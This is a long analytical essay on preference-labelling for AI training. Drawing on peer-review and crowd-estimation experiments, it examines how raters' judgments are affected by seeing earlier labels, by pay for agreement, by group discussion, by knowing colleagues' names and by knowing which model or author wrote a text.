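In the Lorenz experiment, students' first guesses at the number of Swiss murders had an arithmetic mean of 838 and a geometric mean of 174. The true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues judged groups by the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to huge guesses, but showed students the arithmetic mean. Students who saw this inflated figure raised their guesses, which had mostly been too low, and this happened to reduce the group's error slightly.

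There are two reasons not to take this as an argument for showing answers. First, in their theoretical analysis, Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often influence brings the group closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that other measures could give different results. In the example with the guess of 1,180, influence helps nine times out of ten, but the tenth time the wild guesser gets the extra weight and the group's answer is 520. The average error over the ten possibilities is 90, the same as without influence. Second, a company can deal with wild guesses more easily by taking the median. The median of those ten first answers is 80, an error of only 20, and nobody has to see anyone else's answer.

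### What carries over to preference labels

Almaatouq and colleagues studied only estimates of positive quantities with a true value. Most labels on AI outputs are choices or scores on a short scale, where nobody can be wrong by a factor of ten. If five raters use a scale from 1 to 5, one eccentric rater can shift the average by at most 0.8 points. Influence improves numerical estimates mainly by reducing extreme guesses, so most AI labels would gain little of that benefit.

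Simoiu and colleagues cite Koriat (2015), who found that when people made choices, group interaction improved accuracy if individuals did better than chance and reduced it if they did worse. Showing raters earlier labels would therefore tend to entrench a shared misconception, like the one the pharmacists took from their faulty reference table.

Many preference labels have no correct answer, and Lorenz and colleagues suspected that herding would be stronger in such cases because there are no facts to limit it. The company may still want to know what share of users prefer response A. But a count taken after raters have seen the majority's preference also includes people who switched, like the ten dissenters in the earlier example, so the company has to ask raters for their own preference before showing them the majority's.

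A more basic difficulty is that people often form an opinion only when asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. They distinguish non-attitudes, where someone answers without having an opinion, from constructed preferences, which depend on the considerations that come to mind. In one case, a rater twice scored an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 out of 100 one time and 54 the other. Such a reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depends on which the rater thinks of first.

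The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and most of the rest as signs of confusion about the task. These percentages describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of what each exchange was about. Still, about a third of the cases involved real considerations that conflicted. A colleague's score of 54, shown beside the reply about Kanye West, could easily have made the rater think of "evasive" first.

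Showing earlier labels would also spoil the main test for weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues test for them by asking the same person about the same thing twice, or about two versions with slightly different wording. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of harm ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. If raters had seen the same earlier label both times, they would probably have been more consistent without having firmer views of their own. A repeat test has to hide the rater's own first answer for the same reason.

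Averaging may not remove these inconsistencies, because they can tend in one direction. In the harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so a company can't easily keep inconsistent raters from rating early, when everyone after them would see their labels.

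Sometimes raters disagree because they understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive. Showing raters each other's labels does little to fix this, because "A is better" doesn't show which meaning the rater had in mind. Clearer instructions and worked examples on other items address the misunderstanding without revealing anyone's label for the item being rated.

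### Paying raters for agreement

How raters are paid affects how much they copy each other. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) found that people copied more when they were rewarded for their own accuracy than when they were rewarded for their group's. The study had 141 people in 23 groups mark places on a map of London, with two attempts at each of 16 questions. On half the questions, they saw a star marking the average of their group's first attempts before they made their second. Accuracy earned entries in a prize draw, and the researchers varied whether the entries depended on the individual's own answer or the group's average.

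When people were paid for their own accuracy, the star made their answers more alike and the group's average less accurate. The researchers put the probability of each effect above 99%. When people were paid for the group's accuracy, there was little evidence that the star had either effect. The researchers estimated the star's effects separately under each scheme, so this is weaker evidence that the schemes differ than a direct comparison would be. But the result fits Banerjee's herd externality, since only people paid for the group's accuracy have a reason to care whether their copying makes the group less accurate.

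Bazazi and colleagues did not test paying raters to agree with the majority, which some annotation projects might do because agreement is easy to calculate. The incentive to copy should be stronger under such a scheme, because following the majority pays even when the rater is sure it is wrong. Suppose five pharmacists label the painkiller answer in turn, each sees the earlier labels, and the company pays a bonus for matching the final majority. If the first three write "safe", the majority is settled. The fourth may be certain that the line about alcohol is inadequate, but saying so can't change the outcome and will cost her the bonus.

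If raters earn a bonus for agreeing with one another, hiding the labels prevents copying but leaves part of the incentive to conform. A pharmacist who expects most of her colleagues to write "safe" still earns more by writing it too. The bonus rewards predicting other people's labels, so the company would lose the minority objections it most needs to hear. Dismissing raters whose agreement rate falls below a threshold has the same effect, with a larger penalty.

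Rewarding agreement with the designers' own labels is more defensible when the rater's job is to apply the designers' policy, as in OpenAI's screening of applicants for InstructGPT. For factual judgments, a company can mix in items whose answers it has established independently and pay for accuracy on those. Some theoretical models that Bazazi and colleagues cite include an extra reward for being right when most people are wrong, but this also requires a known answer. When raters report their own preferences, there is no correct answer to score against, and a flat fee with checks for inattention at least doesn't pay them to misreport.

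If a company shows labels after raters have locked their first answers, and keeps both the first and revised answers, it can learn from who changes their mind. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the Lorenz data and found that students gave the others' answers slightly more weight than their own, about 0.53 on average, with wide differences between individuals. The Swiss–Italian border is 734 km long, and the geometric mean of the whole group's first answers was 302 km. Among students who barely changed their answers after seeing the others', one version of the method gave 714 km. Students' reported confidence did not help identify better answers. The evidence for the method comes from only six questions and one pool of students, and in a matter of taste, a rater who never budges may just be stubborn.

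### A trial on preference pairs

None of these experiments had people choose between AI responses to train a model, and Ghafouri and colleagues measured raters' inconsistency without varying whether they saw earlier labels. Any estimate of the size of the effect on preference data is therefore a guess from neighbouring fields. A company could measure the effect on its own platform without making up any labels. It would take pairs of responses on which two earlier raters disagreed and show the next rater one of the two labels, picked at random. If raters who saw "A is better" chose A more often than raters who saw "B is better", the difference would be the label's effect, since the labels were assigned at random.

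For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, the trial needs roughly 1,570 labels in each group, or about $9,400 in total at $3 a label. It would need more labels if each rater judged many pairs, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Since the trial uses only pairs that had already divided raters, it would overstate the effect on easy pairs. A third group that saw no label would show whether seeing "A" and seeing "B" shift raters' choices equally, and would give the company ordinary blind labels for the same pairs.

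## Whether raters should discuss cases and know who the others are

In a discussion, a rater hears the reasons for a colleague's judgment, which a label alone doesn't give. If she knows who is speaking, she can also weigh those reasons by what she thinks of the speaker. The best-tested example is peer review of grants and papers, where expert reviewers usually record a judgment before they confer. Some organizers have let researchers randomize what happens after that.

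### Experts who see other experts' scores

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short research proposals online. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range so that it lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. These reviewers changed their score in 47% of cases, nearly always towards the invented ones. In 30 control reviews, reviewers saw only their own score again and could change it, but none did.

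The reviewers were anonymous to each other, so they had little reason to agree out of politeness. Most changes were only one point, but in a close competition one point can decide who gets the money. The organizers based the awards on the first scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of the six winners would have kept their places if the organizers had used the revised scores.

The invented scores contained no information about the proposals, so following them could improve a reviewer's score only by luck. But the reviewers believed the scores were real, and in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, Teplitskiy said it is generally good to consider other experts' opinions. He was more concerned that some groups changed their scores more often than others. Women did so about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most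 highly cited reviewers about 24 points less often than everyone else.

These differences don't seem to reflect who judged better. The researchers measured a review's quality by how far its score was from the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same proposal. By that measure, women did as well as men, and a reviewer's citation record made almost no difference. When such a group confers, the people who hold their ground have more influence on the result, whether or not they are more accurate. Hiding names did not prevent this, because reviewers differed in how readily they gave up their own view.

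Reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. These groups are not directly comparable, because reviewers at the top of the scale could only see lower scores and those at the bottom could only see higher ones. Reviewers who had given middle scores were randomly shown higher or lower ones, and they changed their scores about half the time in either case.

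Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, pooled this experiment with a second one, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals for grants of up to $50,000. This time the invented scores were randomly low, middling or high, regardless of the reviewer's own score. Across both experiments, reviewers who saw lower scores lowered their own by 0.76 points and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own. The gap was smaller among reviewers whose first scores were middling, with a drop of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, or 0.66 and 0.50 after adjusting for the exact first score. Much of the asymmetry therefore comes from first scores near the ends of the scale.

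The second experiment also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. When reviewers saw scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments dealt with the proposal itself, often with its faults. The share was 74% when they saw higher scores and 62% when they saw scores in line with their own, where more reviewers wrote that they trusted their judgment or agreed with the others. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism leads experts to look for weaknesses, and that sharing scores therefore favours proposals with few faults over those with the best balance of strengths and faults.

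This is the reverse of the result on the news site in the previous section, where only fake upvotes had a lasting effect. Even within grant review, *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports that applications discussed online ended up with higher scores than those that were not, although the ones discussed weren't chosen at random. So a company can't assume that sharing scores will always push them down. But if its experts behave like Lane's, scores will fall most for answers that some raters love and others dislike, and the chatbot will learn to write answers that nobody objects to.

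### Who speaks first

A discussion could also go wrong as a cascade does, with everyone following whoever speaks first. The largest test of this, *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), took place at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. It covered 1,544 papers whose outcome seemed uncertain and whose reviewers disagreed. Each paper typically had three or four reviewers, who submitted written reviews and scores and then discussed the paper in an online forum without seeing each other's names.

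For 755 of the papers, the organizers emailed the reviewer who had given the highest score to ask them to open the discussion, and later asked the reviewer who had given the lowest score to contribute. For the other 789 papers, they made the same requests in the opposite order. They asked both reviewers each time so that the two groups of papers would differ in who spoke first but not in who took part. Nobody told the reviewers about the experiment until it was over.

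Not everyone did as asked, but enough did to make a large difference:

| | Highest scorer asked to open | Lowest scorer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions the highest scorer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions the lowest scorer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Opening reviewer's average first score (out of 6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

Slightly fewer papers were accepted when an enthusiast opened the discussion, though more should have been accepted if groups followed the first speaker. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the order made no difference (p = 0.122, or 0.104 by the test in the journal version of Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023). The 95% interval runs from 8 points fewer acceptances to 1 point more, so any advantage from having an enthusiast speak first is probably very small.

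The scores support the same conclusion. Reviewers who opened the discussion moved their scores towards the average of the first scores, down by 0.10 points when the enthusiasts were asked to open and up by 0.20 when the critics were. Other reviewers' changes offset these moves, so the average score for a paper rose by only 0.01 in both groups. The spread of scores shrank by about a fifth in both groups.

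The trial doesn't rule out social influence in general. Reviewers did move towards each other, and the experiment had no group that went without discussion. It varied only the order of speaking, after all reviewers had committed to a score and could read each other's reviews, so the first post in the forum revealed little new about its writer's opinion. In a cascade, by contrast, later raters have not yet recorded an opinion when they see the earlier ones.

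Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have been anchored to their own first opinions, which would have protected them from the opening speaker's influence. They also note that earlier studies found first speakers influential. In work by McGuire and colleagues (1987), the first solution anyone proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of its members' private opinions did. But the first speakers in that study had chosen to speak, and people who like to go first may also argue hardest. When Weisband (1992) picked the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence than a volunteer, although the group knew the choice was random and may have discounted the speaker's opinion because of it.

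Once all its raters have recorded a judgment, a company can therefore probably let anyone open the discussion. The trial doesn't show whether this holds for raters who talk before they rate. It may also understate the first speaker's influence on raters who spend two minutes on an item, since they are less committed to their first answer than a reviewer who has written a full report.

### Agreement inside a panel and between panels

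Scores usually move closer together after a discussion, as they did at ICML. Researchers can test whether the scores also become more reliable by having separate groups discuss the same cases and checking whether the groups reach the same verdict.

Hofer and colleagues (2000), whose work was one of the starting points for the ICML trial, had raters discuss cases in a task much like paid rating. Thirteen physicians read the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious problems such as kidney failure, and rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. They worked alone at first, then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

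The physicians' ratings can be used to compare discussion with simply averaging. Reliability here is a number that is 1 if two ratings of the same record always match and near 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. If a hospital averages the two ratings from each pair, the reliability of that average is:

reliability across pairs / ((1 + reliability within pairs) / 2)

The bottom row of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

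| Reliability | Cause, before discussion | Cause, after | Quality of care, before | Quality of care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Across pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Average of a pair's two ratings | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

After discussion, physicians agreed much more with their partners but hardly more with other pairs. Averaging the two partners' first ratings would have been about as reliable as averaging their ratings after the discussion.

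Even before they had discussed a record, partners also agreed with each other more than with other physicians. Hofer and colleagues suggest that people who work in pairs learn to be consistent with each other. If so, raters who share a chat channel could become less independent even on items nobody has mentioned there.

The same pattern is stronger in grant panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05, no better than chance. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists this experiment with two earlier ones, from 2007 and 2012, and concludes from all three that panels agreed with each other less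 after discussion than individuals had before it.

One explanation is that each panel works out its own idea of what a score means. In the 2023 version of the ICML study, Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis of panel conversations which found that talk about how to use the scale was pivotal in making panels differ. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, add that in US National Institutes of Health meetings, panel members' scores are anchored to those that the few assigned reviewers announce.

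Suppose one group of pharmacists decides that a single line about alcohol earns the painkiller answer 3 out of 5, and another group decides on 4. If the company checked agreement only within each group, both groups would look reliable. It would then train its reward model on scores that depend partly on which group rated the answer. The company could detect this by sending a sample of items to two groups that don't talk to each other and comparing their final scores.

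Discussion doesn't always have such a large effect on agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers' separate assessments of European research grant proposals agreed closely with each other and with the score given after a consensus meeting. The proposals may have been unusually strong, which would help explain the agreement. Discussion is also expensive, but according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

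The alternative is to spend the same money on more independent ratings, though a company may need many of them. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews for four research funders, estimates that a funder would need 8 to 15 independent reviewers per application for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75. Few funders can afford that many, and few companies would pay for them on every item. Even so, having three raters discuss an item does not make up for the missing ratings.

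### What discussion can add

The strongest reason to let raters talk is that one of them may notice a fact the others missed. Suppose the user who asked about the painkiller mentioned ten messages earlier that she takes a blood thinner. Four of the five pharmacists read only the last exchange and label the answer "safe". The fifth reads the earlier messages, sees that she takes a blood thinner, and labels it "unsafe". If they vote separately, the wrong label wins four to one. If the fifth pharmacist points out the message, the others can check it themselves and change their labels for a good reason.

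The experiments with invented scores are not evidence against this kind of exchange. Teplitskiy and colleagues deliberately showed reviewers a summary of opinions without any argument, which they describe as a lighter form of interaction than persuasion. Hofer's physicians did exchange facts, but the results were disappointing, perhaps because misread records caused little of their disagreement compared with differences in how strictly they judged care. Discussion should help more when raters work quickly through long conversations, because they are likely to miss more.

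Discussion should help less when raters have read the same words but value them differently. Two pharmacists who disagree about whether one line on alcohol is enough can compromise, but neither has corrected the other. Their compromise would also hide the kind of disagreement that Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve. One way to separate corrections from compromises is to have raters share what they noticed without their verdicts. A colleague can check an observation such as "She mentions a blood thinner in her second message", but "I gave this a 2" mostly gives him a score to move toward.

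Even facts can bias the result if raters share only the bad ones. In the second experiment by Lane and colleagues, some reviewers who had seen lower scores said they found weaknesses on a second look that they had missed at first, although the invented scores didn't mention any. Reviewers who saw high scores searched less. A company that wants a fair second look should therefore ask raters to check for missed strengths as well as faults. Offering only the chance to revise may achieve little, since nobody in Teplitskiy's control group took it.

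How much these results matter also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. When raters apply the designers' preferences, every rater should see the designers' answers to questions, or each group will develop its own version of the policy. When raters supply evidence, discussion is useful only if it brings out facts. Deliberation is most justified when a panel acts as an authority, since its members are supposed to hear objections before they decide. But if two equally representative panels deliberate on the same question and reach opposite decisions, the rule depends on who served on the panel.

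### Showing raters each other's names

At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Rastogi and colleagues tested whether reviewers should know who they are talking to. They randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two groups, with 289 reviewers in each. Reviewers of the same paper could see each other's names during the discussion in only one of the groups. The organizers hid the authors' names from all reviewers. The meta-reviewers, who oversaw the discussions, could see the reviewers' names in both groups.

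The researchers then checked which reviewer's first score was closest to the final decision, meaning the highest score for an accepted paper and the lowest for a rejected one. They looked at 484 papers that had both senior reviewers, such as professors and industry scientists, and junior ones, such as graduate students. The closest reviewers were all senior for 50% of papers when names were visible and 40% when names were hidden. They were all junior for 25% and 29% of papers, respectively. The shift towards senior reviewers was statistically significant (p = 0.04), while the share of papers accepted was about the same in both groups.

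Chance in the assignment probably explains some of this ten-point gap, but not all of it. Seniors wrote about 63% of the reviews in the group with visible names and 60% in the other, so they would have been closest slightly more often even if nobody had deferred to them. The trial couldn't show whether the decisions got worse, since nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. If senior reviewers judge better, deferring to them could help.

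Reviewers wrote about 0.53 posts per paper when names were hidden and 0.46 when they were visible, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Seniors accounted for nearly all of it, with 0.49 posts when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Juniors posted about equally often either way, although people often argue that anonymity helps them speak up. The posts' average politeness, rated by a language model from 1 to 5, was 3.73 with names hidden and 3.71 with names visible, so anonymity did not make reviewers noticeably ruder.

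One argument for showing names is that raters can give more weight to a colleague who knows the subject. If only one of five raters is a pharmacist, the other four should probably listen to her about doses. But a name can also reveal rank, reputation and sometimes gender, so a label such as "pharmacist" would be a better way to show expertise. Whether raters would use it well is uncertain. Teplitskiy and colleagues told reviewers whether the invented scores came from people in their own field or another one, and reviewers changed their own scores about as often either way (48% against 46%), though some may not have noticed the description.

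The company can also account for expertise without telling the raters anything, by choosing who judges which items or by giving some labels more weight. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026) supports focusing on these measures. Boudreau concludes from 52 experiments in working peer-review systems that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know, while many changes to the process alter people's behaviour without much effect on their judgments.

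The other argument is that people may take more care when colleagues know who wrote a comment, as several UAI reviewers said in a survey. The trial offers little support for this, since named reviewers posted slightly less and were no more likely to say that their colleagues had put in real effort. Raters who are anonymous to each other can still be accountable to the company, as the UAI reviewers were to the meta-reviewers. The company needs only a fixed pseudonym or rater number to follow up on careless work.

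Knowing names also makes it easier for people to pressure each other outside the system. Of 167 reviewers and meta-reviewers who answered the question, 12 said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's identities, nearly all of them at other venues. Some said that a paper's authors had learned the reviewers' names and then tried to influence the reviews. If paid raters' bonuses or jobs depend on agreeing with one another, and they know who else has the same items, they can settle on an answer in a private chat before any of them starts rating.

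## Whether to tell raters which model, or whether a machine, wrote the text

Journal editors decide whether to tell reviewers who wrote a paper, just as a company decides whether to tell raters which model wrote a text. Reviewers know the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. Editors have argued for decades about which is fairer, and a few have run trials in which only some reviewers see the names. These trials are the largest tests so far of how an author's name affects an expert's judgment of a text.

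### What an author's name does to a review

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe a trial at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups and showed only one group the authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all of the 500 papers then received reviews from two members of each group.

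The researchers used the blind reviewers' verdicts to measure each paper's quality, then tested whether sighted reviewers scored prominent authors' papers higher than that quality would predict. An author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied the odds of a positive score by 2.10, a famous author by 1.63, and a top university by 1.58. If a paper would otherwise have an even chance of a positive score, the company affiliation raises that chance to 68% and the famous author to 62%.

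Reviewers who saw authors' names gave almost the same average score as those who didn't, so seeing the names mostly raised scores for known authors and lowered them for unknown ones. On a leaderboard, where only relative positions matter, this is more damaging than raising every score equally.

The estimates may be too high for two reasons. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and sighted reviewers favoured papers from top universities and companies, so some may have chosen a paper because they already admired its authors. The quality measure was also rough, since the scores two blind reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers in ways those scores don't capture, even a sighted reviewer who ignored the names would seem to favour them. Tomkins and colleagues note that the estimates could instead be too low, because the papers themselves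 carried no names, even for the sighted group.

Sending every reviewer the same text avoids the problem of measuring quality. Okike and colleagues (2016) wrote a fake manuscript about communication during surgery, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and sent it to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), the journal already let authors choose single-blind or double-blind review, so neither format should have seemed odd to reviewers.

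In Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), Okike described an experiment in which 62 reviewers saw the authors' names on a paper and 57 did not. Those who saw the names recommended acceptance 19 percentage points more often and rated the paper about one point higher out of ten. Seeing the names improved their opinion of the methods and results. The researchers had also planted five subtle errors in the paper, and seeing the names did not change how many the reviewers noticed, which averaged fewer than one in both groups.

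Okike's manuscript had only prestigious names, so it couldn't show whether an obscure name does harm. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effects of both a prestigious name and an obscure one, using a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation couldn't explain any difference in the reviews. The researchers showed each reviewer one of the two names or neither, so no reviewer saw a false name. In the three main groups, the invitation to review named no author, so reviewers couldn't accept or decline because of who wrote the paper.

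| Author shown on the paper | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| Nobody | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Nobel laureate | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Showing the laureate's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 percentage points, and showing the novice's name raised it by 17. Reviewers who saw the laureate's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although all reviewers saw the same data. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person improves judgments of their work. They doubt that reviewers were trying to win favour, because the authors would never learn who the reviewers were.

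Reviewers' experience, measured by their citations, didn't change how strongly the name affected their recommendations. A company therefore shouldn't assume that experts can ignore a famous model's name.

This effect is much larger than the one at WSDM. Showing the laureate's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by 3.2, compared with showing no name. Few names would influence reviewers as much as a Nobel laureate's, and blind reviewers were almost evenly split on whether to reject this paper, so a name could easily sway them. Because the study used only one paper, we don't know how much the names would have mattered for an excellent or terrible one.

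Two other groups also saw the name in the invitation, which affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named the laureate and 28.5% when it named the novice. Reviewers who knew the paper was the novice's when they accepted were less harsh than those who found out later. This reduced the novice's disadvantage, and what remained was no longer statistically significant. On a rating platform where people pick their own tasks, a visible model name could similarly attract that model's fans or critics. To prevent this, the company would have to hide the name in the task list as well as on the rating screen.

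### Why other trials found little

Okike told Retraction Watch that several randomized trials from 1998 had found no bias when reviewers knew the authors' names. Blank's 1991 trial at the *American Economic Review*, which Tomkins and colleagues summarize, randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be reviewed with the authors' names either shown or hidden. Hiding names made no significant difference to authors from the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked institutions, but authors from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names.

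In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), Pleskac, Kyung, Chapman and Urminsky compared blinded and unblinded reviews of 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who could see authors' names favoured papers with more senior coauthors and papers with white rather than Asian first authors. But male first authors had a small advantage that was larger when reviewers couldn't see names. The two formats' lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40%, and much of the difference between the formats was noise.

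Some trials probably understate the effect of names because blinding often fails. In a 1990 randomized trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers. The rest of the blind group wasn't actually blind, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

Most authors in these trials were also not famous. A name the reviewer doesn't recognize can't sway the review much, so the average effect across hundreds of ordinary authors will be small even if a few names have a large effect. AI developers are more like the laureate, because there are only a few big ones and most raters have an opinion of them. The trials with famous names are the better guide to how a model's name would affect ratings, although their exact numbers don't apply to models.

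Showing raters a model's name can make them agree more without making them more accurate. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers of the same paper disagreed more when they couldn't see who wrote it. The article describes this as a loss of reliability, but it could equally mean that the reviewers judged more independently. Tomkins and colleagues mention the standard argument that reviewers who see names should agree slightly more because they share a liking for famous authors.

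Pleskac and colleagues tested something closer to accuracy and found that sighted and blind ratings were about equally good at predicting which submissions would eventually be published. Journals often see authors' names too, so if anything this test should have favoured the sighted reviewers. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that seeing names did not improve the ratings enough to justify the risk of favouring one group over another.

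### When the label says "human" or "AI"

Companies that have raters compare a model's answers with human ones, such as the ideal answers Katya wrote for Mercor, have to decide whether to tell raters which is which. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested the effect of telling them, using *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. Each of 556 people then compared five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched the target style.

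The researchers randomly assigned people to see no labels, true labels, or swapped labels, which credited Queneau with the AI's text. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into gaps between scores. Without labels, the gap is ln(55.3/44.7), or 0.21 in the AI's favour. With true labels, it is ln(47.8/52.2), or −0.09, so the labels shifted the gap by about 0.30. Leaderboards often use the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One Bradley–Terry unit equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points, so the shift is roughly 52 points, enough to change an expected win rate from 50% to 57%.

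The published confidence intervals imply that the true shift could be anywhere from about 21 to 84 points. Blind raters had a modest but statistically significant preference for the AI passages, but raters who saw true labels had no clear preference.

This result compares human with machine authorship, so it doesn't show how raters would be affected by knowing that one response came from Claude and the other from Gemini. The labels also named a celebrated author, since one read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Some of the 52 points may therefore reflect Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found a similar bias, but only with language models as the judges.

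Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found much less. They had an AI model write two stories of about 200 words and gave each reader one, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to the AI, or to nobody. The 254 readers in the analysis rated the stories from 1 to 7 on qualities such as creativity and enjoyment. The average was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and chance could easily explain the differences. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% interval for the gap between the human and AI labels runs from about 0.2 points in favour of the AI label to 0.6 in favour of the human label.

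The labels did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for the AI. Readers who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who saw the AI label. A company that wants to know whether a poem is good probably doesn't want guesses about effort to affect the score.

The average effect may also be small because larger, opposite effects cancel out. Readers who felt positive about AI were much more willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, while those who felt negative were more willing when it had the human label. If paid raters behave the same way, a label's net effect will depend on whom the company hires, and a new batch of raters could shift the scores even if the model hasn't changed.

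The two experiments also differ in format. Haverals and Martin's participants saw both labels side by side and had to choose, so even a slight leaning could decide a close choice. Todasco and Cesare showed each reader one label above one story, and excluded the 43 of the original 300 readers who could not recall the label afterwards. Preference pairs use the side-by-side format, which makes a label harder to overlook.

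Labels may matter more when raters check text carefully than when they judge it by taste. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles, using a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each person saw only one label, which appeared on all 32 comments.

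| Label | Average logic score for comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, and the label hardly affected their scores. The human label therefore cut the gap between sound and flawed comments by about two thirds, from about 1.4 points without a label to about 0.5, though people still rated the flawed comments lower.

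The AI label, by contrast, changed little compared with no label. Nahar and colleagues also found that people who saw either of the two mainly human labels finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests that they checked less. Raters of chatbot answers usually know that a machine wrote them, so this bias may seldom arise. But a rater who trusts one developer's model more than another's could relax in the same way and miss mistakes in the answers where a company most needs to find them.

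### When raters know the model's name

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied what people believed about the model itself. They recruited 162 people online, and each used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first read a web page that introduced a model by name, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of the people, a better model from the same family for another third, and a worse one from that family for the rest.

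People then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write to a recruiter and make up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated its usefulness and ease of use, and separately its intelligence, before the first task and after the last.

The description affected ratings before participants had typed anything. The "oversold" group, which had read about a better model, gave higher ratings than the "undersold" group, by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use and by 0.66 for intelligence. After the three tasks, both groups had a more realistic view, but the gap had not fully closed.

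This persistence is more striking because the oversold group used weaker models on average than the undersold group, since nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst. If people had rated only what they experienced, the oversold group should have ended up giving lower ratings.

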